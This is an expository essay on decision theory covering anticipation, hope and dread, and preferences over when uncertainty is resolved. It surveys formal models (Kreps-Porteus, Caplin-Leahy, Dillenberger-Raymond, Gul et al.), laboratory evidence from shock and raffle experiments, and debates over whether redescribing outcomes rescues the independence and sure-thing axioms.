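Loewenstein's agent knows what the outcome will be and decides only when to have it. If the outcome is uncertain, the agent may learn which outcome to expect well before it occurs. The moment she learns this is called the *resolution of uncertainty*. *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory* (Pope and Selten, 2010) gives the example of someone who takes up a business opportunity that will produce a gain or a loss at time 10. She might learn which it is at time 1 or only at time 9.

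Early news of an outcome helps a person plan, because she can borrow against a gain or start economising after a loss. But Pope and Selten also describe someone who pays two dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars. The ticket returns one dollar on average, so its main benefit may be the hope of winning. If so, the buyer will want the draw as late as possible.

*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) presents a model in which an agent can prefer to get news on one date rather than another, even if it can't use the news. The agent chooses between *temporal lotteries*, which specify the chance of each outcome and when each part of the uncertainty resolves. In a simple case with two dates, the agent computes its expected utility after each possible piece of news at the first date, applies a transformation f to each of these values,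 and averages the results.

Suppose a gamble yields a utility of 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the agent learns the result at the first date, its expected utility at that date will be either 1 or 0, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × f(1) + 0.5 × f(0). If it learns the result only at the second date, its expected utility at the first date is still 0.5, so the gamble is worth f(0.5).

| Transformation | Early resolution | Late resolution |
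|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x² | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| f(x) = x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f(x) = √x | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The agent prefers early resolution if f is convex and late resolution if f is concave. If f is a straight line, the timing makes no difference, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, where the two gambles are the same compound lottery. Kreps and Porteus show that if f is curved, no single utility function on the payoffs can represent the agent's choices. The square root also fits the buyer of the lottery ticket. If winning is worth 1, her one-in-a-million chance is worth 0.000001 when the draw is immediate, but 0.001 when the draw is later and she can hope in the meantime.

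The formula does not explain why the agent has this preference. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) call the preference "pure psychic" to distinguish it from the planning value of learning one's income early. They also note that researchers have recently questioned what the model implies about timing. Pope and Selten admire the idea of temporal lotteries but reject the axiom Kreps and Porteus use to derive the formula.

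A preference for early news can also have a practical cause that an observer overlooks. Ergin and Sarver (2012), in *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, discuss an employee who may get a promotion in several years. If she has no savings and cannot borrow, she cannot spend more today even if she learns that the promotion is coming. She may still want to know, perhaps because of another decision that the economist does not observe. Ergin and Sarver prove that a broad class of preferences for early resolution is equivalent to having such a hidden action. The corresponding preferences for late resolution are equivalent to facing a hostile opponent who acts between the early and late dates and could exploit early news.

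One of their examples suggests how to separate the explanations. A student must rank two schools, but another student has priority at one of them and may take the place. The matching procedure gives neither student any reason to misreport their preferences, but the first student may want to know whether both schools are open to her before she puts effort into comparing them. If she is just anxious for the result, the authorities can help by running the match earlier. If she wants to avoid unnecessary effort, letting the students choose in turn helps, but an earlier match doesn't. Kreps and Porteus's model cannot capture the second motive, because it makes the preference for early news equally strong whether or not the student has a ranking to work out.

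### Mental states as prizes

In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, Caplin and Leahy (2001) model anticipatory feelings explicitly. Their two-period theory treats the agent's mental states as the prizes. A separate function determines the agent's mental state in each period.

The calculation starts in the second period, when each physical outcome produces a mental state. The agent's mental state in the first period depends on its present circumstances and on how likely each second-period mental state is. The agent assigns a utility to the mental state in each period and adds the two utilities. It then averages these totals over everything that might happen and chooses the option with the highest average.

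Suppose the employee has an even chance of promotion next year. Her mental state next year will be worth 10 if she gets it and 4 if she doesn't. This year, looking forward to a promotion she is sure of is worth 3, being resigned to missing it is worth 0, and the anxiety of not knowing is worth 1.

| | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told now, promoted | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Told now, passed over | 0 | 4 | 4 |
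| Not told, promoted | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Not told, passed over | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Being told now is worth 8.5 on average and waiting is worth 8, so she wants to know now. If suspense made her hopeful instead of anxious, and hope were worth 2, waiting would be worth 9 and she would rather wait. Her choice depends on whether the feeling of not knowing is worth more or less than 1.5, the average of the two feelings that could replace it.

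Caplin and Leahy can keep expected utility because they include feelings in the prizes. Savage's "states of the person" already allowed for hope and dread, but his theory did not explain how they arise. In Caplin and Leahy's model the agent chooses only actions and information, and its beliefs then generate its feelings, so it cannot simply decide to feel hopeful. Pope and Selten describe this as a two-layer process in which emotional states emerge automatically and the agent maximises expected utility over them. The predictions therefore depend on the function that turns beliefs into feelings. The employee may ask for the news or avoid it, depending on the assumption made about suspense, and psychological evidence is needed to determine which assumption is right.

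Caplin and Leahy show that anticipatory feelings can also make an agent's choices inconsistent over time. By the second period, the feelings from the first have passed, and the agent may no longer want to carry out the plan that produced them.

### Levels of belief and changes in belief

Other models leave out mental states and attach utility directly to beliefs. Dillenberger and Raymond (2019), in *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences*, give a general formula that covers many of them. The agent starts with a prior belief π about the outcome. In period 1 it receives a signal i with probability P(i), and its belief becomes pᵢ. In period 2 it learns the outcome x. Its total utility is

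V = Σ π(x) u(x) + Σ P(i) ν₁(π, pᵢ) + Σ P(i) Σ pᵢ(x) ν₂(pᵢ, x).

The first term is the ordinary expected utility of the outcomes. The second is the expected utility of moving from the prior belief to the new one in period 1. The third is the expected utility, in period 2, of moving from that belief to certainty about x. The agent cannot act on the signal, so any preference between signals comes from the second and third terms.

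In Dillenberger and Raymond's example, a high and a low outcome are equally likely. A good signal raises the chance of the high outcome from 1/2 to 3/4, and an equally likely bad signal lowers it to 1/4. Suppose a belief that the high outcome has probability p is worth p². Without a signal, the agent's belief in period 1 is worth 0.25. With a signal, it is worth 0.5 × 0.5625 + 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.3125 on average. The good signal adds more than the bad one takes away because p² is convex.

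This calculation uses the belief the agent holds after the news. Dillenberger and Raymond call a model *posterior-anticipatory* if utility in each period depends only on the belief at the end of that period, and they classify Caplin and Leahy's model this way. In a *prior-anticipatory* model, utility depends on the belief at the start of the period. The signal then has no effect on utility in period 1, because the agent starts that period with a belief of 1/2 either way, but it does affect the belief at the start of period 2. If p² applies in both periods, the expected utility from beliefs is as follows.

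| Belief that counts | Signal | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the news | yes | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.8125 |
| After the news | no | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Before the news | yes | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |
| Before the news | no | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The signal is worth 0.0625 in both models, so we cannot tell which model is correct by watching the agent choose between signals at a fixed prior. Dillenberger and Raymond prove that a prior-anticipatory formula can reproduce every posterior-anticipatory preference. Some prior-anticipatory preferences have no posterior-anticipatory formula, because the prior-anticipatory formula has an additional term for how the agent feels about its chances before any news.

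That term matters for Allais's lotteries. If the agent learns everything in period 1, a posterior-anticipatory model evaluates only certain outcomes. Averaging their values gives ordinary expected utility, which rules out the common pattern of choices. In a prior-anticipatory model, the agent also has an experience before the draw that depends on the odds, and the value of that experience need not be linear in the probabilities. The model can therefore combine Allais's pattern with a preference for more or less information. Earlier work had not used prior-anticipatory models.

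In a third kind of model, utility depends on how beliefs change. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed the best-known example in 2009. In their model, the agent feels good news as a gain and bad news as a loss. Suppose that, in both periods, a rise in the probability of the high outcome adds the size of the rise to utility, and a fall subtracts twice its size. If the agent learns the outcome in one step, its belief moves from 1/2 to 1 or to 0, and the expected utility of that change is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25.

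If the agent receives the signal first, the expected utility of the first change in belief is 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. After a good signal, the belief rises by a further 1/4 with probability 3/4 and falls by 3/4 with probability 1/4, which is worth 0.1875 − 0.375 = −0.1875. The second change is worth the same after a bad signal. The total is −0.3125, so the agent would rather hear everything at once. Under Bayes' rule the expected rises and falls are equal, so when losses count double, expected utility falls in proportion to the total distance the belief is expected to move. The signal increases this distance because the outcome may reverse the hope or fear that the signal created.

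Dillenberger and Raymond use such preferences to distinguish the models. A taste for early news is compatible with all three, because in each it requires only that the relevant function be convex in beliefs. An agent with a taste for *one-shot resolution* is indifferent between learning everything in period 1 and learning everything in period 2, but prefers either to receiving the news in parts. This taste is more informative, because they prove that no agent with a prior-anticipatory or posterior-anticipatory utility function can strictly prefer one-shot resolution.

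With two outcomes, let h(p) be the agent's utility from holding belief p at the stage the signal affects. Waiting gives the agent h(p), and learning the outcome now gives it an expected utility of p × h(1) + (1 − p) × h(0). If the agent is indifferent between the two at every prior, h is a straight line, so partial news doesn't change its expected utility either. A utility function on changes in belief avoids this result, because a belief of 3/4 can feel different to someone who has just risen to it than to someone who has held it all along.

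*Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2009) models an agent who evaluates a compound lottery stage by stage without necessarily maximising expected utility. In this model, preferring one-shot resolution is equivalent to showing Allais's pattern of choices. Dillenberger and Raymond show that the equivalence does not hold in their more general additive model, so evidence of one behaviour is not necessarily evidence of the other.

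An agent's choices also don't fully determine how much of its utility comes from its beliefs. In the table above, beliefs after the news are worth 0.5 in period 2 with or without the signal. This is the average value of becoming certain of the outcome, and one could equally count it as part of the outcome's value. Dillenberger and Raymond settle the question by convention, assigning zero utility to a belief that does not change. Any preference that fits their general formula also fits this version, so the convention excludes no behaviour. But it means that the size of the belief terms in a fitted model does not directly measure how much the agent feels.

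### The path of risk

All these additive models value each period, or each step from one belief to the next, separately and then sum the results. A person looking back on a long wait may instead remember the moment when success seemed most likely, or the moment when it seemed least likely. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, allow for this by valuing the whole path, called an *evolving lottery*, which lists the agent's consumption and its probabilities for the final prize in every period. Before any news arrives, the agent does not know which path it will follow, so it chooses a lottery over paths.

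Only beliefs about the prize count as part of the path, which separates the model from Kreps and Porteus's. Gul and colleagues imagine a patient who has a genetic test on 1 October and will get the result on the afternoon of 15 October. The test works only in people with a certain blood enzyme, which she can have checked on 8 October or on the morning of the 15th. The check shows whether the genetic result will be informative, but on its own it reveals nothing about her health. In their model, she must be indifferent between the two dates, because her beliefs about her health are the same on every day either way. In Kreps and Porteus's model, she may care about the date, but if she doesn't, she must also be indifferent between getting both results on the 8th and getting both on the 15th. A patient who is impatient to know about her health but has no interest in the enzyme for its own sake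 fits only Gul and colleagues' model.

In the version that Gul and colleagues use for applications, the agent adds up its utility over the periods and gives extra weight to the best and worst points on the path, which they call the *peak* and the *trough*. Suppose an agent has an even chance of a prize, receives some news at a middle stage and learns the result at the end. If each period's utility is just the probability of winning, the ordinary sum has the same expected value in all the following arrangements, but the average peak and trough differ.

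| News at the middle stage | Average peak | Average trough |
|---|---|---|
| Full result: chance becomes 1 or 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Partial good news: chance becomes 3/4 or 0 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Partial bad news: chance becomes 1 or 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

Partial good news raises the average peak because some eventual losers expect to win for a while. An agent with a positive weight on the peak therefore prefers partial good news to the full result, while an agent with a negative weight prefers the full result because it dislikes having its hopes raised. Partial bad news lowers the average trough because some eventual winners have lower expectations for a while. An agent with a positive weight on the trough therefore prefers to learn the full result at once.

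These weights limit what one can infer from a preference for hearing everything at once. An agent with a negative weight on the peak and a positive weight on the trough dislikes both kinds of partial news, although its utility depends only on how high or low its beliefs are. Dillenberger and Raymond's result holds for models that add up utility across periods, so the preference is evidence of utility from changes in belief only if the agent's utility is additive. Gul and colleagues also prove that an agent who welcomes more information in every period must value paths additively.

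The agent's history also matters because of the peak and the trough. Gul and colleagues consider people whose retirement savings are in a fund they never adjust, so checking the balance has no practical use. If both weights are positive, news can benefit a saver by setting a new peak or hurt them by setting a new trough. After good news, looking again is attractive because a new peak is close and a new trough is far away. After bad news, the saver may prefer not to look. Two savers with the same expectations today can make different choices about checking because one of them has already seen a much higher balance.

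## Do people's choices show that anticipation carries utility?

If dread makes waiting unpleasant, some people should be willing to give something up to get a painful event over with. If people enjoy looking forward to a treat, they should sometimes choose to have it later. And if they care what they believe while they wait, they should care about when they receive news, even if they cannot act on it. Experimenters have observed all three kinds of choice, but people might also make these choices because they are impatient, want to plan ahead, are curious, or have their attention drawn to one option.

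### Waiting for a kiss or a shock

Loewenstein tested his idea with a survey of 30 undergraduates. He asked them the most they would pay now to get a kiss from a film star of their choice, to avoid a non-lethal electric shock, to gain $4, to avoid losing $4 and to avoid losing $1,000. He told them to assume that every event was certain to happen, either immediately or after a delay of three hours to ten years.

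On average, the students would pay 1.78 times as much for a kiss in three days as for an immediate one, but only 0.64 times as much for a kiss in ten years. They would pay 1.84 times as much to avoid a shock in ten years as to avoid one now. The sums of money lost value with delay in the usual way.

Ordinary time preference cannot produce this pattern. Someone who discounts the future should pay less both to get the later kiss and to avoid the later shock, while someone who gives the future extra weight should pay more in both cases. At ten years, the students paid more only to avoid the shock. Their answers about money are less informative, because anyone who can borrow and save at the market interest rate has reason to discount money at that rate, however they feel about waiting.

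Loewenstein chose a film star's kiss partly because planning and scarcity could hardly explain a wish to delay it. A student might want a short delay to prepare, but the students generally preferred waiting three days to waiting one, and three days allow little more preparation. The kiss is also as scarce today as it will be in three days.

The survey is weaker evidence for the size of the effect. Nobody paid anything or received a shock. The average of 1.78 has a standard error of 0.49, so it is only 1.6 standard errors above 1, and a few very keen students could account for the difference. The averages also fit Loewenstein's model only loosely. In the model, two brief events can differ for one person only in their vividness, α, and the more vivid event should gain more, or lose less, at every delay. But the kiss gained more than the shock at three days and less at ten years. The model can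 fit both averages only if people differ from one another, or if anticipation fades at different rates for pleasure and pain.

Loewenstein also asked people how much they would want to be paid immediately for cleaning a hundred hamster cages, an unpleasant three-hour job. They asked for an average of $30 to do it within the next week and $37 to do it in a year's time, and only 2 of the 37 respondents asked for less for the later date. A year of dreading the job could explain the difference, but a student may also want more for promising an afternoon a year ahead without knowing what else will be happening then.

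In another question, 84 per cent of 37 undergraduates preferred to have dinner at a fancy French restaurant next weekend rather than this weekend. Loewenstein then added the same lobster dinner on the third weekend to both options, and 57 per cent wanted the French dinner this weekend, so at least 41 per cent must have switched. He attributes this to people gaining less from postponing the French dinner when they already have the lobster to look forward to. The students may simply have wanted a longer gap between two rich meals.

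The switch violates independence, a condition in the theory of choice over time that resembles the axiom for lotteries. Loewenstein thinks the condition is less compelling for choices over time. Only one ticket is drawn in a lottery, so a prize on another ticket seems irrelevant. But all three weekends will happen, and what happens on one can affect how people feel on another.

Experiments with real shocks avoid the weakness of hypothetical answers. Loewenstein cites several from the 1950s and 1960s, including one in which rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one. In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006) gave people shocks and used functional magnetic resonance imaging to record their brain responses while they waited. Some participants dreaded the wait so much that they chose a higher voltage soon over a lower voltage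 later.

Impatience can't explain this choice, since a person who discounts the future should want to delay a shock even if it gets no weaker. Curiosity probably doesn't explain it either, because the participants knew what was coming. Even in trials without a choice, the people Berns and colleagues call extreme dreaders showed a faster rise in activity in parts of the brain's pain network than the others did while waiting. Berns and colleagues conclude that dread comes partly from attention to the coming shock, and not only from fear. If so, someone who can think about something else may have less to gain from a quick shock.

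### News that nobody can use

A preference for early news is harder to interpret, because people may want the news for planning. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that even someone with standard preferences should want to learn their future income early. A good test therefore has to offer news that participants can't use for planning.

Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, ran such a test with 700 participants at the University of Michigan. Each participant took a numbered raffle ticket on arrival. The experimenter rolled a ten-sided die in front of them and covered it with a cup before anyone could see the result. A participant won $10 if the die and the last digit of the ticket were both odd or both even, so everyone had a 50% chance of winning. Participants then chose between two kinds of clue about whether they had won, saw the clue,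 and answered unrelated questions for about 30 minutes until someone lifted the cup.

The clue was a coloured ball that the computer drew from one box for winners and from another for losers. With one pair of boxes, losers always saw a black ball and winners saw a red one half the time, so red proved a win and black lowered the chance of having won from 1/2 to 1/3. Masatlioglu and colleagues call this clue *positively skewed*, because it can resolve more of the uncertainty about winning than about losing. With the *negatively skewed* clue, winners always saw red and losers saw black half the time, so black proved a loss and red raised the chance of having won to 2/3. The two clues move beliefs by the same amount on average, so a general taste for more or less information gives no reason to prefer either.

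Each participant chose from only one pair of options. The researchers then asked how many cents the participant would need to be paid to switch to the other option. The last column averages these amounts, counting as negative the answers from participants who preferred the second option.

| First option | Second option | Participants | Chose the first | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | No information | 79 | 70% | 7.6 cents |
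| Positively skewed | Negatively skewed | 78 | 79% | 20.5 cents |
| Positively skewed | No information | 75 | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Negatively skewed | No information | 57 | 72% | 11.3 cents |
| Unskewed partial clue | No information | 63 | 81% | 16.3 cents |

The participants could do nothing with the clue while they sat in the laboratory, so planning is a poor explanation for their choices. They also did not have to work out what a ball would mean, because the instructions gave the chance of each colour and what that colour implied about winning. The premiums are small in absolute terms, but the raffle was worth only $5 on average.

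Curiosity may explain why most people wanted the full answer. But someone who only wants to know the result should value the full answer at least as much as any partial clue, and has no reason to prefer one of two equally informative clues. Participants offered the positively skewed clue valued it more than others valued the full answer. Hope is a better explanation, because the positively skewed clue can bring certain good news, while its bad news still leaves a one-in-three chance of a good result.

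The appeal of a certain win doesn't fully explain these choices either. In one clue from another pair, red raised the chance of a win to about 0.86 and black lowered it to about 0.31, so neither colour made the outcome certain. Of the 78 people who chose between this clue and its mirror image, 74 per cent picked the positively skewed one.

These choices also limit how utility can depend on belief. If a chance p of winning is worth p² to an agent, the agent wants early news but is indifferent between the two skewed clues in the table. If the chance is worth p³, the agent prefers the positively skewed clue, because p³ rises more steeply than p² near certainty.

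In a second experiment, 78 per cent of the 250 participants preferred the full answer to no information. Masatlioglu and colleagues then offered the 54 people who had refused it a choice between a positively skewed clue and a less informative, unskewed one. If they disliked all information, they should have chosen the less informative clue, but only 44 per cent did. With so few people, this result is compatible with random choice, but it suggests that many who refuse the full answer want to avoid learning bad news for certain more than they want to avoid information.

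Outside the laboratory, Masatlioglu and colleagues found a similar preference among people considering hypothetical genetic tests and among 600 online participants who took short intelligence tests. The online participants could learn whether they ranked above a high mark, below a low mark, both or neither. Most ranked the fullest feedback first, but 21.5 per cent preferred to learn only whether they had beaten the high mark, and 8.3 per cent only whether they had fallen below the low one. Feedback on intelligence may be useful, and people start with different beliefs about their own, so this result is weaker evidence than the raffle for a pure taste for hope.

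The raffle results look reliable from the checks done so far. In *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024) obtained the same results from the original data and confirmed them with other statistical tests. A reanalysis cannot show whether new participants would choose the same way, but the first experiment ran in two waves, in 2015 and 2017, and participants in the five treatments common to both made similar choices (*Online Appendix for Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*).

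*Paying For Confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010) tested whether people want information they cannot use once other explanations are controlled for. According to Masatlioglu and colleagues, participants learned the outcome as soon as it was determined, so they had no time to hope or worry. Their preference for early news after making a decision was much weaker than in other studies, as one would expect if the wait matters. But they also wanted information before the decision, to feel confident about a choice that was obvious without it. Some demand for useless information therefore comes from wanting to feel sure of one's decision.

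The other is a 2022 experiment by Faruk Gul and co-authors, which seems to contradict the preference for positive skew. The average participant preferred a negatively skewed clue to the full answer when the chance of a prize was 1/3, but most preferred the full answer when it was 2/3. Masatlioglu and colleagues object that the experiment changed the starting chance and the skewness together, so we cannot tell which mattered.

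### When the description changes the choice

The red or black ball in the raffle could also be described as the first draw of a two-stage lottery, rather than as a clue about a hidden result. A second draw would then settle the prize. The participant would have the same chances at the same times. If only beliefs about those chances carry utility, as in the formal models that treat clues and compound lotteries as equivalent, the description should make no difference.

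Nielsen, in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, found that people's choices do show that anticipation carries utility. Participants preferred to learn early when the choice involved information about a result, but late when it involved a compound lottery. They paid for information in one treatment and paid to avoid it in the other, so they were not indifferent. According to an earlier summary of the experiment, for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, the outcome had already occurred in the first case and was still to be determined in the second. If that explains the difference, people may want to know a result that already exists but enjoy hoping for one that is still open.

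Diecidue, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and skewness of information revelation*, tested this account in the first of three experiments and ruled it out as the cause of the different timing preferences. In their most comprehensive experiment, participants preferred early news whether it was described as information about a result or as a stage in a lottery, which conflicts with Nielsen's result for compound lotteries. When the news was partial, they preferred positively skewed news if it was described as information and symmetric news if it was described as a stage.

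Framing therefore explains some of the disagreement over skewness, but not why Nielsen's participants wanted to delay the resolution of compound lotteries while Diecidue and colleagues' participants did not. A preference for positive skew in one setting also doesn't establish a general fact about how beliefs carry utility.

People may also care about the effort of keeping track of new information. In *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, most participants chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an uncertain probability all at once, for both gains and losses. Many models, including Kreps and Porteus's, imply that the preference should be the same for values and probabilities. The paper's explanation is "process utility", which concerns how people process information as it arrives. If following a changing probability is tedious, someone may choose to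 learn it all at once even if they don't care about hope or disappointment.

### Attention and wishful thinking

In *Beliefs and Utility* (2016), Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann used possible electric shocks to test how attention affects when people want bad news. Most participants preferred to learn sooner whether shocks were coming, but later news became more attractive when the setting made it easier to keep their minds off the shocks. This fits the view that dread depends on thinking about the event. The same person may therefore want early news in an empty waiting room and late news during a busy week, so an experiment in one setting cannot measure how much dread matters to that person in general.

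If a belief is painful to hold, people might also avoid the pain by believing something else. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 1,714 participants. Participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They were less likely to identify these threatening patterns correctly than the others. Engelmann and colleagues interpret this as wishful thinking, since a participant who misread a threatening pattern had less reason to be anxious.

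People made more mistakes about the threatening patterns than about the safe ones, which general nervousness would not explain. The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Higher rewards for accuracy reduced it only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. It disappeared when the patterns signalled possible gains instead of losses, which suggests that people were escaping a bad feeling rather than seeking a good one.

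This evidence differs from the choices about timing. A participant who takes a stronger shock to shorten the wait has weighed the dread against the pain, whereas one who misreads a pattern has not necessarily chosen anything and may not know that anxiety affected the answer. The experiments show that threatening prospects can distort beliefs, but they do not measure how much people would give up to be rid of the anxiety.

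### Why the choices don't settle how people should choose

If someone takes a stronger shock now to avoid dreading a weaker one later, dread has weight in her decision utility. She suffers less overall only if the dread would have been worse than the extra pain, but she would make the same choice if she had merely overestimated how bad the wait would be. To find out which is true, an experimenter would have to measure her experienced utility, which means measuring how she feels during the wait and during the shock.

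Even if her prediction is accurate, the stronger shock may not be her best option. Falk and Zimmermann's results suggest that distraction can reduce dread, and reading a book is less unpleasant than a higher voltage. Anyone who advises her to count the dread should also ask whether she could avoid it less painfully, which an experiment that offers only two shocks cannot show.

Nielsen's results are also hard to interpret because people's choices alone don't show whether the way a situation is described changes how waiting for a result feels. Suppose one person would pay to learn a result early under one description and pay to learn it late under the other. Both payments could be sensible if the description changes how the wait feels, but at least one is wasted if the wait would feel the same either way.

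The fact that many people make a choice also doesn't show that it is rational. Many people choose lottery 2 and lottery 3 in Allais's example, and defenders of the independence axiom reply that those people are making a mistake. They could say the same about people who pay for a clue they cannot use. Someone who thinks the payment is rational needs to argue that it is reasonable to have preferences about the feelings it buys, and that an agent can care about those feelings without making inconsistent choices.

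## Is utility from anticipation compatible with the axioms of expected utility?

Under the independence axiom, what a prize adds to the value of a gamble depends only on how good the prize is and how likely it is. The other prizes in the gamble make no difference. Hope and dread do not work this way, because they respond to all the odds at once. If an outcome x is worth u(x, p) to someone who faces the odds p, the whole gamble is worth

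Σ p(x) × u(x, p),

and mixing it with another gamble changes the worth of each outcome as well as its probability. Two gambles can then swap places in the agent's ranking when the agent mixes each of them with the same third gamble, which the axiom rules out.

Pope and Selten give the example of a patient with a rare nerve disease. In 50 months he has a 45 per cent chance of going blind, a 45 per cent chance of losing his sense of balance completely and a 10 per cent chance of suffering no ill effects. He will find out which after 46 months. A treatment would remove the danger to his balance but raise the chance of blindness to 90 per cent. Although he thinks blindness is slightly worse than losing his sense of balance, he takes the treatment because he hates not knowing which of the two is coming.

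Suppose his utility is 1 for good health, 0.1 for loss of balance and 0 for blindness, and that the months of not knowing which disability to expect lower it by 0.1. The last row of the table describes an imaginary treatment that would protect his sight instead of his balance.

| | Blindness | Loss of balance | No ill effects | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real treatment | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
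| No treatment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Imaginary treatment | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The odds without treatment are an even mixture of the odds in the other two rows. Since he would prefer the imaginary treatment to the real one, independence requires him to prefer no treatment to the real one. Instead he ranks no treatment last. Pope and Selten think this is quite reasonable. Some of his reasons are practical, since he can start learning Braille if he expects to go blind, but the example works just as well if he can do nothing except worry.

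### Putting the feeling into the outcome

A defender of the axiom can reply that the table describes the outcomes badly. Going blind after nearly four years of not knowing what to expect is a different outcome from going blind after years of expecting it. Once the descriptions include the worry, the patient who refuses treatment no longer faces a mixture of the other two gambles, because neither contains the outcome "blind after not knowing". His ranking then does not violate the axiom. Similarly, someone who makes Allais's choices can distinguish getting $0 from getting $0 after giving up a sure $2,400.

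The economist Peter Hammond used this move in a 1988 derivation of expected utility. According to Grilo's summary in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), Hammond argues that only consequences should matter to a decision, so anything else that ought to affect it, such as regret, must count as part of the consequences. Hammond also assumes that an agent's choice at any point depends only on the choices and chances still ahead, and that its rule for choosing covers every finite decision tree that can be built from the consequences. Independence follows from these assumptions. The philosopher Richard Bradley also broadly endorses redefining outcomes to protect expected utility, according to Mongin and Baccelli's *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020).

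### The price of finer outcomes

If an agent may redescribe outcomes whenever their choices seem to violate an axiom, the axiom may never rule out any choice. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace this complaint to the first debates over Allais's lotteries. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa remarked in 1968 that this flexibility has a drawback, since "no longer is zero the same as zero".

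The philosopher John Broome developed the complaint in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the case of a traveller called Maurice. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses the case at length. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. Maurice answers that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, so there are two ways of staying at home. He ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home out of cowardice, and this ranking is transitive. Anyone with circular preferences can split an option in this way, so transitivity no longer constrains anybody.

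Baccelli and Mongin add that an axiom defended in this way often holds only because it no longer applies. Their example is the *sure-thing principle*, Savage's counterpart of independence. Under this principle, if two acts have the same consequence in some states, replacing that consequence with another in both acts must not change how the agent ranks them. In Allais's lotteries, the shared consequence is the payout on tickets 35 to 100.

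The psychology behind the redescription can be made into a theory. In 1985, David Bell proposed that a payout below a lottery's expected value causes disappointment, which grows with the shortfall. Suppose an agent values each payout at its dollar amount minus half of any shortfall.

| | Expected payout | Average loss from disappointment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2,409 | 15.0 | 2,394.0 |
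| Lottery 2 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400.0 |
| Lottery 3 | 825 | 276.4 | 548.6 |
| Lottery 4 | 816 | 269.3 | 546.7 |

The agent chooses lottery 2 from the first pair and lottery 3 from the second, as many people do. (Baccelli and Mongin rank lotteries by their worst result instead of the average, but that rule would favour the safer lottery in both pairs.) These choices violate the sure-thing principle if outcomes are just sums of money. But if outcomes include disappointment, a loser in lottery 3 gets "$0 after expecting $825", while a loser in lottery 4 gets "$0 after expecting $816". The last 66 tickets then no longer have the same consequence in both lotteries, so the principle doesn't apply.

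Regret, by contrast, compares what the agent got with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. Someone who chooses lottery 1 or lottery 3 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and misses out on $2,400, so the regret is the same in both pairs. An agent who minimises regret satisfies the sure-thing principle but does not make Allais's choices, at least when one ticket settles both lotteries. The popular label "$0 with regret" is also incomplete, because someone who chose lottery 2 and drew ticket 20 would regret missing an extra $100. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a properly developed redescription can preserve the sure-thing principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

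That makes the principle harder to keep as a source of advice. It does less damage to the idea that disappointment carries utility, because Bell's theory does exclude some behaviour. The simple version above can be generalised so that the agent loses any fixed fraction of the shortfall, not just half. The agent then prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 only if the fraction is below about 0.30, and lottery 4 to lottery 3 only if it is above about 0.63, so no agent of this kind can choose lotteries 1 and 4. The theory can be refuted here even with the finer outcomes, because it specifies how disappointment depends on the odds.

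Schwarz favours this kind of solution, which keeps the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrains the utility function. Mongin and Baccelli call such an approach to regret "utterly unpractical", and Schwarz allows that for some applications it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods and change the rule. He thinks part of the trouble is that both projects are called expected utility theory.

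### Disappointment after a sure thing

Even a well-constrained description of feelings causes trouble for Savage's theorem, which requires preferences over every act that pairs any consequence with any state. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls this requirement the Rectangular Field Assumption and treats it as a problem for Savage's framework. One such act gives "$0 after expecting $825" on all hundred tickets. Anyone who chose it would be certain of getting nothing, yet would also have expected $825. No one can be in that position, so it is unclear what a preference for or against the act would mean.

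Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has the same difficulty, because for each prize, their lotteries include one that yields it for certain. Hammond's theory has it too, because a rule that covers every possible decision tree must cover one whose only consequence is this impossible disappointment. Caplin and Leahy, whose prizes are mental states, also rely on axioms about lotteries over those prizes. Hammond's two requirements are in tension, because the more feelings about uncertainty we include in the consequences, the more trees there are that nobody could face.

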